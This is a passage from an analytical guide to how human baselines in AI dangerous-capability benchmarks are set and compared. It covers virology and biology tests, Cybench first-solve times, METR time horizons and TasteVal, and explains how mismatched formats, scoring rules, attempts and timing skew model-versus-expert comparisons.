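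This is a sensible way to put tests of different difficulty on one scale, but any error in the human score carries over into every model's result. A model that scores 67% on CloningScenarios gets about 0.18 against the published baseline of 60%, comfortably above the experts. If trained molecular biologists who took their time would score 75%, the same model would get −0.32.

The effect is strongest on tests where people did well, because the formula then divides by a small number. If the ProtocolQA baseline were 78% instead of 79%, the result for a model that scored 79% would rise from 0 to about 0.045. The same correction to the VCT baseline would raise o3's result by only about 0.009. So the ProtocolQA baseline needs to be about five times as accurate as the VCT baseline for the two results to be equally reliable.

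Justen found that models' scores on the WMDP biology questions levelled off well below 100%. He suspects that errors in the benchmark's data are part of the reason. If so, the errors affect the human score too, since an expert who answers correctly loses the mark when the answer key is wrong. They also undermine the formula's assumption that a perfect score is possible.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) cites Justen for the claim that models outperform experts. The claim is background there, since the study tests whether AI help improves novices' work in a physical laboratory, and its result doesn't depend on how well FutureHouse's evaluators did on cloning questions. The same citation would be much weaker support for a decision about safeguards. FutureHouse's CloningScenarios score reached Hong and colleagues through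 Justen, whose abstract omits FutureHouse's warning that the score may be too low.

A number that appears in many places can seem well established even if it comes from a single group of people. xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have all made comparisons with the 22.1% baseline, so any flaw in how SecureBio tested its virologists would affect all of them.

### Which baselines to trace first

Tracing a baseline takes time, and it matters most where the model's score is close to the human one. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, August 2026), a RAND study that Dev co-authored, reported that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative about AI progress. The study used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong test takers from weak ones.

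On WMDP, Grok 4.20 scored 91% in biology against a human score of 61%. The model would still be far ahead if the true human score were 75%, so a reader loses little by not finding the RAND paper's list of participants. Epoch AI also considers WMDP and LAB-Bench substantially less informative than VCT about real biological risk, and describes WMDP as testing hazardous knowledge in a textbook-like way.

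On BioLP-Bench, by contrast, Grok 4.1 scored 37% and the human baseline was 38%, so testing a different number of graduate students, or giving each of them an extra hour, could change which score was higher.

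## Checking that people and model took the same test

After finding the study behind a human score, a reader can compare the people's test with the model's on seven points. The table shows which way a mismatch on each point skews the comparison and how to spot it. If neither the model report nor the study covers a point, the reader should record it as unknown rather than assume the tests matched.

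| Point to compare | The model looks too strong if | The model looks too weak if | Clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set and version | its questions were easier | its questions were harder | Number of questions, release date |
| Answer format | it picked one answer and people had to find them all | it wrote its own answers and people chose from a list | "Single-select", "multiple-response", "open-ended" |
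| Images | it skipped image questions that it reads badly | people skipped image questions that they found hard | "Text-only", "multimodal" |
| Scoring rule | it got partial credit and people did not | its refusals counted as wrong answers | "Exact match", "refusal-corrected", number of answers scored |
| Tools | only the model could search | only people could search, or they had AI help | Description of the test conditions |
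| Attempts | it had several tries and people had one | people's best try counted and its average did | "Pass@12", "consensus@32" |
| Summary statistic | the human figure is an average and its own is a best run | the human figure is the best person's | "Mean", "median", "percentile", "consensus" |

### Question set and version

A benchmark can keep its name when its questions change. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has had at least three sizes. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, from April 2025, describes 350 questions from SecureBio. The published version has 322, and the July 2026 release, VCT-V2, has 279. The virologists' average of 22.1% comes from the published version. Reed and colleagues note in a footnote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind tested o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on an early variant with slightly different questions.

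The direction of the bias depends on what the test's makers changed. If they removed questions with wrong answer keys, everyone's scores rise on the new version, so a new model score looks too good beside an old human score. If they removed questions that models had already mastered, the model's score falls and the model looks too weak.

People also tend to answer fewer questions than the model does. SecureBio notes in its April 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that experts often get only a subset of a test. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state how many questions the model answered, how many the full test has, and how they chose the subset, because choosing unusually hard questions sets too high a standard.

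### Answer format on VCT

VCT has a single-select format, in which test-takers pick the one correct answer, and a multiple-response format, in which they identify every correct statement. SecureBio recommends the multiple-response format, and the virologists' 22.1% score comes from it.

OpenAI tested o3 in the single-select format, before SecureBio published its recommendation. The model scored 59%, the same as the older o1, which suggested that o3 was no better at virology problems. SecureBio later tested both models in the multiple-response format, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format could no longer separate the two models. This may not be the whole explanation, since both models still got two in five questions wrong, and the early question set may also have contributed.

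Guessing accounts for some of the difference between the formats. On a single-select question with five options, a guesser is right 20% of the time. On a multiple-response question with five statements, each statement can be in or out of the answer, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible answers and only one earns the mark. The guesser's expected score falls to about 3%. The multiple-response questions in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the company's open-weight model Beam, have between four and ten statements. With four, a guesser would score 25% in the single-select format and 6% in the multiple-response format. With ten, the scores would be 10% and 0.1%.

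Experts rarely guess blindly, but partial knowledge also earns much more in the single-select format. Take an invented virologist who judges any one statement correctly 74% of the time. On a multiple-response question with five statements, she has to get all five right:

0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74 = 0.22

If she instead gets a single-select question with one true statement and four false ones, she judges each statement as before and picks at random among those that seem true to her, or among all five if none does. The true statement seems true 74% of the time and each false one 26% of the time, so on average about one false statement also seems true. Across all the combinations, she picks the right answer about 46% of the time.

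She scores 22% on one test and 46% on the other with the same knowledge, so a model could score twice as high as the experts without knowing any more than they do. The example assumes that her judgements are independent and that every question has five statements, so it doesn't predict what SecureBio's virologists would have scored on a single-select test.

Converting one kind of score into the other doesn't correct for this difference in format. Both o3 and o1 scored 59% in the single-select format, so any formula that uses only that score would give them the same multiple-response score, but their actual scores were nine points apart.

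OpenAI's card for o3 also gives an "average human baseline" of 40%, apparently for the single-select test. OpenAI does not explain where the figure comes from or say outright that people answered in that format, but it reports the figure in the same sentence as the single-select results, and 40% is plausible for that format. If it is a single-select score, two of the comparisons for o3 match formats and one mixes them.

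| Comparison | o3 | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both single-select | 59% | 40% | 19 points |
| Both multiple-response | 44% | 22% | 22 points |
| Model single-select, people multiple-response | 59% | 22% | 37 points |

The two matched comparisons roughly agree, but the mixed one makes o3's lead look much larger. The same mixture inflates o1's lead even more, from 13 points to 37.

In their redrawn chart for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Reed and colleagues flag that the model answered single-select questions while the experts answered multiple-response ones. The expert baseline is well documented, but OpenAI's 40% baseline might have been a closer match because Google and OpenAI both used the early single-select variant. However, nobody outside OpenAI could have checked how the 40% figure was produced.

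### A changed format with a new baseline

In the same card, OpenAI changed the format of another test, ProtocolQA, and handled the human score well. Each original question presents a published laboratory protocol with a serious error added, describes the bad result, and offers several possible fixes. OpenAI removed the options from 108 of these questions so that the model had to write a short answer, which the company considered harder and more realistic.

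The old human score of 79% no longer applied, so OpenAI gave the open-ended version to 19 scientists. Their median score was 42%, and their consensus score was 54%. All of OpenAI's new models scored below the consensus, and only one version of o3 beat the median. That version could browse the web and was "helpful-only", meaning OpenAI had trained it to answer even unsafe requests.

If OpenAI had kept the 79% expert score, a model that scored 45% on the open-ended test would have looked 34 points worse than the experts, even though it did slightly better than the typical expert. That would have been falsely reassuring, whereas the VCT mismatch makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

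OpenAI could not have calculated the new baseline from the old one, because people can recognise an answer or eliminate bad ones when choosing from a list, but must recall the answer when writing it themselves. The size of that difference depends on the question and the person. The format may also affect people and models differently. McCaslin and colleagues report that some test designers have found multiple-response tests harder for models than open-ended ones, since models can make up for limited knowledge by writing well. They also warn that wrong options in multiple-choice tests can contain patterns that help a model pick the right answer.

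The fall from 79% to 42% doesn't measure the effect of the format alone, because different people took the two versions. OpenAI warns that its models may have picked up answers from online discussions of ProtocolQA during training, which would give them an advantage over the scientists even with the new baseline. Reed and colleagues still praise the company for flagging the change very clearly, which it didn't do for VCT in the same document.

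### Text-only questions

xAI tested Grok 4 only on VCT's text questions but compared its scores with the virologists' 22.1%, which also covers the questions with images.

This kind of mismatch usually favours the model, because virologists look at images of their experiments every day, while a model may read them poorly. How much it matters depends on how people score on the text questions alone. Reflection AI reports that experts scored 21.1% on the 107 text-only questions among VCT-V2's 279, only one point below the published average for the original test. The original text questions may have differed somewhat from those in VCT-V2, but the missing images probably explain very little of Grok 4's lead.

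The answer format is a bigger concern. xAI doesn't state which format it used for Grok 4, or how many questions the model answered. Other models' scores suggest it may have used the easier format. In 2026, Reflection AI tested 13 open-weight models on the text questions in the harder, multiple-response format, and the best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%. On the full multiple-response test, SecureBio reported 52.0% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the highest of any model it had tested. It would be surprising if Grok 4 had scored 60% and 71% in that format in August 2025. This evidence is circumstantial, because the web version of Grok 4 may also have been able to search for answers.

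If xAI used the single-select format, OpenAI's 40% is a better comparison than 22.1%. Grok 4's lead would then shrink from 38 points to 20 for the software developers' version, and from 49 to 31 for the web version. Both would still be well ahead of the average virologist, so the mismatch wouldn't undermine xAI's decision to add filters. The mismatch would matter much more for a model that scored 45%.

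Reflection AI's own comparison is easier to check. The company gives the test's release date, how many questions it used and left out, the format, the scoring rule and a human score for the same subset. It credits SecureBio for the human scores on its three other biology knowledge tests but gives no source for the 21.1%. It also doesn't describe the conditions under which the experts took the test.

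### Scoring rules and refusals

Reflection AI writes its scoring rule for VCT as a formula:

Accuracy = (1/N) × the number of questions on which the selected set of statements equals the correct set

Under exact-match scoring, someone who finds two of three correct statements gets no credit, and neither does someone who finds all three and adds a false one. A more generous rule would give credit for each statement judged correctly. Under that rule, the invented virologist would score 74% on the multiple-response questions instead of 22%. A model scored generously would look far better than people scored by exact match, even on the same questions in the same format. Readers can't tell from the word "accuracy" which rule applied, so McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state the rule where it could cause confusion.

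People who sign up for a paid test don't usually refuse questions on safety grounds, as models sometimes do. Counting refusals as wrong answers makes a model look less capable than it is, but excluding them means its score covers only the questions it answered. Excluding them made a small difference on World-Class Biology, a SecureBio test of rare expert knowledge. Beam refused 4.9% of the questions, and its score rose from 37.9% to 39.8% when Reflection AI excluded them. The effect can be much larger when a model refuses most of the questions. SecureBio found that Anthropic's Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions on its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and outscored GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. That score is of little use for comparing Opus 4 with experts who answered questions on a different mix of topics.

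A model's score may also leave out unfinished attempts. Reflection AI ran Beam 30 times on a DNA design task from *ABC-Bench*. Beam passed 23 times, but two attempts ran out of time after repeated faulty tool calls, and Reflection AI excluded them, giving a score of 23 out of 28, or 82.1%. Counting the two as failures would have made it 76.7%. An examiner would normally give zero to a person who ran out of time, so a reader comparing the model with people should check how many attempts the score covers.

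Small technical details can lower a model's score without affecting a person's. Some models copied a dollar sign from the answer template into their replies, and the software treated their clear answers as missing. Reflection AI removed the sign before scoring, which kept those models from looking weaker than they were.

### Tools and help

Reflection AI gave its models no tools on the knowledge tests, whereas the virologists who took the original VCT had internet access. If the experts behind the 21.1% baseline could also search, they had an advantage, and Beam's 31-point lead is more impressive than it looks. When a model scores below people who had better tools, the result is much weaker evidence about its ability.

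If the model can browse the web but the people can't, it may find the answer key instead of working out the answer. OpenAI calls this contamination, and for some tests in the o3 card it reports only the results of models that couldn't browse. On its unpublished test of tacit knowledge, browsing raised o3's score by 7% but didn't help the smaller o4-mini. The answers to that test weren't online, so the gain probably came from background information.

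More human baselines now come from people with AI assistance, which complicates comparisons with models. The people who set the baseline for *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of building AI agents, could use Claude Code, a programming assistant running Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The benchmark's own agent did worse than the better of two human attempts on most tasks. These results don't show how the agent compares with unaided programmers, who would probably have scored lower.

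*TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in AI research, gave its human experts the same AI coding assistant, computing budget and time as the AI systems, but didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. This makes sense because the test is about choosing good experiments, not writing code quickly. For other tests, readers can likewise ask whether the help supplied the skill being measured.

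Time limits are harder to match. The biologists in *ABC-Bench* had up to five hours per task, while Reflection AI stopped Beam after 2.5 hours or 800 messages. A model reads and types much faster than a person, so the shorter limit wasn't necessarily a disadvantage, and equal hours wouldn't have made the test equal either.

### Number of attempts

A model can easily take a test many times, and developers often report its results over several tries. "Pass@1" is the success rate of a single attempt, while "pass@12" counts a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. Pass@12 can be much higher. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 12 independent attempts, because the chance of failing every time is 0.9^12, or about 0.28.

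OpenAI reported that o3 solved 59% of professional-level hacking challenges at pass@12, which counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. Comparing that figure with the share a professional solves in one sitting would be misleading. A fair comparison would give people repeated tries as well. The figure is still useful for judging risk, since an attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once.

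On the DNA design task, Beam's pass@1 was 82.1%, but its pass@3 was 100% because it solved all ten problems at least once in three attempts. Only the pass@1 score is comparable to the scores of biologists who attempted each task once.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of what companies disclose about their testing, lists pass@5 for long-form virology tasks and "consensus@32" for multiple-choice questions on biological risk. Consensus@32 takes the model's most common answer out of 32. If a model answers correctly 40% of the time and spreads its other answers over several wrong options, its most common answer will usually be right, so its consensus score can be far above its score on a single attempt. The closest human equivalent is the majority answer of a group of experts, though 32 answers from one model are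 more likely to share the same misconceptions than answers from 32 experts with different training.

### Mean, median, percentile or best

Even if everything else matches, the result can depend on which expert score the developer chooses. In OpenAI's tacit knowledge test, the experts' consensus score was 80%, while the 80th percentile among scientists with doctorates was 63%. None of the models tested for OpenAI's o3 card beat the consensus, but all except o3-mini beat the 80th percentile in its chart. A report that gave only one baseline could have described the same models as better or worse than the experts. The label also needs checking, because OpenAI calls the 54% baseline for open-ended ProtocolQA a consensus score in the o3 card and an 80th percentile in its later card for GPT-6 Astra.

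Some human figures are not statistics of the group. Reflection AI writes that 33% on SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test "exceeds the median score" of expert biologists, so the median is below 33%. In discussing the results, Reflection AI calls the same 33% the "human-expert accuracy reference". A reader who saw only that passage could take it for the median, which would make the experts look slightly better than they were. For World-Class Biology, Reflection AI compares 14% with the experts' mean, so the two tests use different kinds of reference.

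*TasteVal* sets its baseline even higher by taking the best human attempt on each task. If one expert scores 80% on the first of two tasks and 40% on the second, and another scores 40% and 80%, each averages 60% but the baseline is 80%. A model that averaged 70% would beat both experts' averages and still fall below the baseline.

A person's score is hard to compare with a model's when it covers very few questions. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.5 outperformed all but one expert on World-Class Biology, and that expert had answered only two questions.

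## Human times in cyber and AI research benchmarks

Most human baselines in biology are percentages. In cybersecurity and AI research, evaluators more often use the time people took, or would take, to do a task that the model attempted. Time suits these fields because many of their tasks are pass-or-fail, and because the work ranges from a couple of minutes to several days. "The model can do tasks that take a person two hours" is also easier to picture than a score, but evaluators can arrive at the two-hour figure in very different ways.

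Model reports can use "human time" for different kinds of figures, so the reader has to find out which one is meant. Researchers may have timed people at the task, or the figure may come from a hacking competition's log of when the fastest team finished. In other cases nobody timed the task, and an expert estimated how long it would take.

### First-solve times in Cybench

Cybench (spelled CyBench in xAI's cards) is a set of 40 challenges from four capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams solve security puzzles and prove it by finding a hidden string of text. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) rates the difficulty of each challenge by its first-solve time, the time the fastest team took. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Competitions give the first team extra points or prizes, so teams have a reason to hurry.

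First-solve time was a good measure of how difficult a challenge was for models. None of the eight models in the 2024 paper solved a challenge without guidance if its first-solve time was above 11 minutes, while most attempts at challenges with shorter times succeeded. The limit depended on how testers set up the model. In a joint test, the US and UK AI safety institutes got a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve a challenge with a first-solve time of 75 minutes.

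A time in minutes looks exact, but the researchers had to work it out differently for each competition.

| Competition | Challenges used | Teams | How the researchers got the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackTheBox | 17 | 4,493 | Fastest of the eight teams that solved every challenge, counted from the start of the competition |
| SekaiCTF | 12 | 981 | Automatic announcement of the first solve, minus the time the challenge came out |
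| Glacier | 9 | 831 | Automatic announcement of the first solve, minus the start of the competition |
| HKCert | 2 | Over 500 | Estimated from announcements that organisers wrote by hand |

HackTheBox supplied the most challenges to Cybench but published no first-solve times. For each of these challenges, Cybench uses the lowest time among the eight teams that solved all of them. This leaves out any team that was faster on one challenge but failed another, so the true first-solve time may be shorter than the one Cybench reports.

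The two HKCert times are estimates. The organisers announced 4 hours and 52 minutes into the competition that four teams had solved a challenge named MOTP. They had released a second wave of challenges at the four-hour mark without listing them. Zhang and colleagues assumed that MOTP was in the second wave because the organisers classed it as easy, so they recorded 52 minutes. If it was available from the start, the time should be 4 hours and 52 minutes.

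That guess probably affects one of the paper's results. With step-by-step guidance, the hardest challenge GPT-4o solved has a first-solve time of 52 minutes, and an example elsewhere in the paper shows it solving MOTP with this kind of guidance. Its hardest solve was therefore probably a challenge whose human time nobody recorded. Readers can discover this only because the researchers explained their reasoning in an appendix, which is more than most model reports do for their human baselines.

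Even an exact first-solve time leaves out the slower teams and the ones that failed. Suppose 100 teams attempt two challenges, and the first-solve time is 30 minutes for both. Ninety teams solve the first challenge within an hour, but only five solve the second, and four of those take a day. The two challenges would look equally hard in Cybench.

The fastest of several thousand teams is also a poor stand-in for a working professional. A challenge with an 11-minute first-solve time may take an ordinary security specialist an afternoon, so a reader who takes 11 minutes as a typical human time will underrate a model that solves it. Because a team has several members, 30 minutes on the clock can be two hours or more of work. The clock also starts when the organisers release a challenge and keeps running while a team works on other puzzles, so a long time can mean that the challenge was hard or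 that the teams got to it late.

### What model reports do with Cybench

xAI reports that Grok 4 solved 43% of Cybench without guidance, but gives no human times beside that score. Of 40 challenges, 43% is about 17. The card doesn't list which 17, so a reader can't look up their first-solve times and find the hardest challenge that the model solved.

The benchmark also can't, on its own, support xAI's later claim that Grok 4.1 was substantially below human experts, because it doesn't include a human success rate. At least one team solved each challenge, so the teams' combined success rate is 100% by construction, and any model that misses one challenge falls below it. No single group of professionals attempted all 40 challenges. The closest figure to a human success rate is that eight of the 4,493 HackTheBox teams solved every challenge in their competition. xAI also didn't define "expert",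 which the comparison requires.

### Whole attacks

A capture-the-flag challenge typically tests one skill, whereas a real attack combines many. The claim that Grok 4 performs below a human professional came from an unnamed third party's tests of whole attacks, so it can't be based on the Cybench result. xAI ran Cybench in Inspect, software from the UK AI Security Institute, but anyone can use Inspect, so this isn't evidence that the Institute did the unnamed testing, and readers can't trace the claim to its source.

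The Institute also has a test that comes closer to a whole attack, a 32-step exercise on a simulated network. It estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish, an average of 37.5 minutes per step, but some steps may take longer than others. If the last eight steps would take a person half of the 20 hours, a model that completes the first 24 has done 75% of the steps but only 50% of the work, measured in human time. A report that gives the number of completed steps next to "20 human hours" may lead readers to multiply the fraction of steps completed by 20 hours, which is valid only if the steps take equal time.

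The 20 hours are also an estimate, and estimates for long tasks can be very inaccurate. The best evidence on the size of the error comes from METR, which has both estimated how long its tasks would take people and timed people doing them.

### How METR times people

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, so METR needs a human time for every task in its suite. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

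According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it hires are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Those who do the software tasks have more experience than those who do the machine learning or cybersecurity tasks. Participants generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible.

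In its original 2025 study, METR paid people extra for speed or success. An attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. The models had no time limit.

METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.33 hours. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person, which makes sense for times that can vary severalfold.

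Like a first-solve time, METR's recorded human time excludes failed attempts. A task recorded at 2 hours would stay at 2 hours if seven more people tried it and gave up. The people who succeed are probably faster than average, so the recorded time understates how long most professionals would need, and a model that completes the task gets too little credit. The effect should be strongest on long tasks, because someone who needs nine hours fails under the eight-hour limit.

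METR warns of a bias in the opposite direction. It thinks its human times are probably too long because the people it hires are new to the project, while a professional at work knows the code and the colleagues who wrote it. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. No one has published the size of either bias, so a reader can't tell which is larger.

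### Long tasks that nobody timed

If nobody attempted a task or nobody succeeded, METR uses a researcher's estimate of the time, sometimes made with an expert's help, or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

These substitutes are most common for long tasks, which largely determine the strongest models' time horizons because those models complete nearly all the short tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of them. The previous suite had 14 such tasks, six of them with measured times, so the measured share fell from 43% to 16%.

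Accounts for the general public can omit this detail. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the tasks as ones that "humans had also completed" and defines their difficulty as the time human testers took. That is untrue of most long tasks in the January suite.

In March, METR (2026) measured how noisy its human times are. For 80% of individual attempts by skilled people, the time was within a factor of about three of the task's "true" length. Estimates were noisier, with 80% within a factor of about four. For a task that a researcher estimates at 16 hours, that range is 4 to 64 hours. If the UK AI Security Institute's 20-hour estimate were as noisy as METR's, its range would be 5 to 80 hours.

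Timing several people gives a more accurate estimate of a task's length. METR's noise model implies that 80% of averages from three successful people would fall within a factor of about 1.8 of the true length. One more timed attempt at a long task could therefore improve a time horizon estimate more than several additional tasks with guessed times.

METR's figure for how closely estimates match measured times may still be too favourable, because it covers only tasks that at least one person finished. When nobody could finish a task, the researcher probably had less to go on, and there is no measured time to check the estimate against. Estimates can be closer in other fields, as they were for FrontierFinance's financial modelling tasks.

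Random errors in researchers' time estimates also bias the longest task times upward, because the tasks with the highest estimates include more than their share of overestimated ones. METR concludes that most of its longest tasks are probably shorter than listed and that the horizons of the most capable models are too high as a result. When METR capped every task at eight hours to correct for this, recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10 to 15%. A statistical correction that adds artificial noise to the data and extrapolates back to no noise suggested a cut of about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out anything from 0 to 60%.

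### Doubling the times of the longest tasks

The effect is easier to see in a small example. METR assumes that a model's success rate falls smoothly as tasks get longer. Its formula can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls with length. When t equals h, the fraction is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the model's results across all the tasks.

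In a hypothetical suite of five tasks, the model's success rates stay the same, but the last column doubles the human times of the two longest tasks.

| Task | Model's success rate | Human time | Human time, longest two doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| B | 67% | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| C | 50% | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| D | 33% | 8 hours | 16 hours |
| E | 20% | 16 hours | 32 hours |

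With the original times, the formula fits exactly when the 50% horizon, h, is 4 hours and β is 1. For task E, it gives 1 / (1 + 16/4), or 20%. With the doubled times, the best fit has an h of about 5.2 hours and a β of about 0.75, so the horizon rises by about 30% even though the model's performance is unchanged.

The 80% horizon, which equals h × (1/4)^(1/β), falls instead, from 60 minutes with the original times to about 49 minutes with the doubled ones. The model's successes on D and E now count as successes on much longer tasks, which flattens the fitted curve, so it drops to 80% sooner and to 50% later. A developer could therefore quote the 80% horizon to look cautious or the 50% horizon to look impressive.

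The doubling has little effect on a weaker model's horizon. An earlier model with a 50% horizon of one hour on the original times, and the same β of 1, would fall to about 53 minutes. The newer model's horizon would then be 5.9 times as long as the older one's, up from four times. If the two models came out a year apart, the horizon would seem to double every 4.7 months instead of every six. Errors in the times for a few long tasks can therefore make progress look faster, as well as making one model look stronger.

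The example exaggerates the effect, because two of five tasks is a large share, while METR's suite has about 230 tasks with different weights. But METR's eight-hour cap is a similar change in the opposite direction, and it also moved recent models' 50% horizons much more than older models'.

If instead all the human times are wrong by the same factor, the horizons are wrong but the growth between them is still correct. For example, doubling every time in the table doubles h for both models.

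### The same model, a different suite

When METR replaced its suite in January 2026, it retested some models. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose from 4 hours and 49 minutes to 5 hours and 20 minutes, and other models' horizons changed more.

| Model | Old suite | New suite (January 2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
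| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, giving 26 of the changed tasks a new human time. It also switched to different testing software, which can affect a model's score. On the old tasks, Opus 4.5's time horizon was 289 minutes with the old software and 270 with the new, so the new tasks account for the whole increase in its horizon. METR attributes most of the changes in horizons to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

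Most of METR's new horizon estimates were within the old margins of error, which are very wide. For Opus 4.5, the 95% interval was 110 to 1,268 minutes on the old task suite and 170 to 729 on the new one. The estimated doubling time of horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because older models' horizons went down and newer models' went up. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

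The table is already out of date. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent models' 50% horizons, in some cases by up to 20%. The correction would have lowered the 320 minutes a little without any change to the tasks or the human times. In May, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. Anyone who reuses a METR horizon should therefore record the suite name and the date of the estimate.

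A larger update came on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as tasks that are more open-ended. If nobody has timed the new tasks, the horizons of the best models depend on estimates even more than they did in January. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's own account of the update, has an appendix on difficulty estimation and baselining that may give a newer figure than five out of 31.

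Some of the new tasks have no human time. In one, models designed tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The human comparison in these cases is a judgement or a score, so it raises the same questions about participants and conditions as the biology baselines.

A time horizon in a model report may not come from METR's task suite. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives a horizon of 30.9 minutes, which can't be compared with METR's horizons in hours because the tasks were mathematics problems and the model had to solve them without writing out its reasoning. METR doesn't impose that restriction.

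### RE-Bench and help from AI

RE-Bench is a set of AI research tasks from 2024, five of which are in METR's suite. *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out that METR let the people who set its human times use language models. It applies METR's method to WeirdML, a machine learning benchmark, but its human baseline is a median AI researcher without AI help. People finish sooner with AI help, which shortens the task times and gives a model a shorter horizon for the same ability. The two horizons are therefore based on different human baselines.

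The WeirdML analysis also used a language model to estimate how long each task would take a person. Its results fit a single growth curve very well, but that is no evidence that the estimates are right, because the fit would be equally good if every estimate were three times too long.

When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon using only the tasks whose text has never been public, it fell 40%, from 11 hours and 59 minutes to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by no more than 10%. Only five of the roughly 230 tasks are from RE-Bench, but all five are public, and they account for almost the entire drop. On one of them, the success rate had risen from 0% for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6.

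METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained the model on the public tasks, and Anthropic said it had not. METR considers the scores legitimate and notes that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at this kind of optimisation problem. The horizon estimate remains fragile because nearly five hours of it depend on a handful of tasks, and changing the human times for those tasks would change the estimate again.

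### Annotators' estimates in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, includes annotators' estimates of how long each task would take a human. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) used these estimates to calculate a second growth rate for time horizons, to check its main result against tasks that METR hadn't written.

The estimates are good enough for that purpose if their errors are about the same at every task length, since a constant error doesn't change the growth rate. They are much weaker evidence that a particular model can do two hours of a programmer's work. It is hard to judge how long a repair takes without doing it, especially for someone who has seen the finished repair and forgets the time needed to find the fault. If annotators underestimate the time for long tasks more than for short ones, the growth rate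 is wrong too.

Human times for SWE-bench Verified tasks matter when a developer converts the percentage of tasks its model solved into human hours, but not when it reports only the percentage. Readers of the converted figure need to know whether the hours are annotators' estimates.

### TasteVal

TasteVal, from October 2026, shows how much a benchmark's creators can disclose about a human baseline in AI research. A person or a model describes each experiment, and a separate AI agent called the Coder writes and runs the code. The Coder is always Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and isn't told whether a person or a model wrote the instructions.

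*TasteVal* describes the 24 experts' research experience and names some of their recent employers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks. Each expert had 4 to 16 paid hours to read about the field before starting. Each attempt, human or model, could then use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful graphics processor, and 120 hours in total. The experts worked for a median of 67 hours. An average human run cost $9,123, including a salary of $119 an hour, while an average run of the best model, Opus 5.5, cost $282. *TasteVal* suggests that the model might do even better if as much were spent on it.

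The comparison is a ratio of times, called the "compute multiplier". If the best expert needed 20 hours on the processor to reach a score and a model needed 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 has a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its lead in final scores is much smaller. It averaged 1.14 on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1. The two figures can differ this much because the last few improvements in a run can take many hours, so a slightly better researcher may reach the expert's final score long before the expert did. Quoting only "2.3 times the experts" would mislead most readers about the gap in quality.

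The interval from 1.15 to 4.37 leaves out uncertainty about the human baseline. The calculation repeatedly resampled the tasks and the models' runs but kept the experts' results fixed. The best result among two or three people on a task depends on who signed up, and another 24 experts might have set a higher or lower standard. The full uncertainty is therefore wider than the interval.

The experts may also have been slowed by the unfamiliar setup. In the best human attempt at each task, a monitor rejected 5.6 experiments on average, compared with about 0.5 for Opus 5.5. The monitor usually rejected a person's experiment because the description was too vague for the Coder. Across all the human attempts, rejections became 69% less common between the first and last 10 hours on the processor, which suggests people were learning how to instruct the Coder. Rejected experiments used no processor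 time, and the creators don't see clear evidence that the setup held the experts back. The setup did add to the experts' working hours, but the multiplier doesn't count those.

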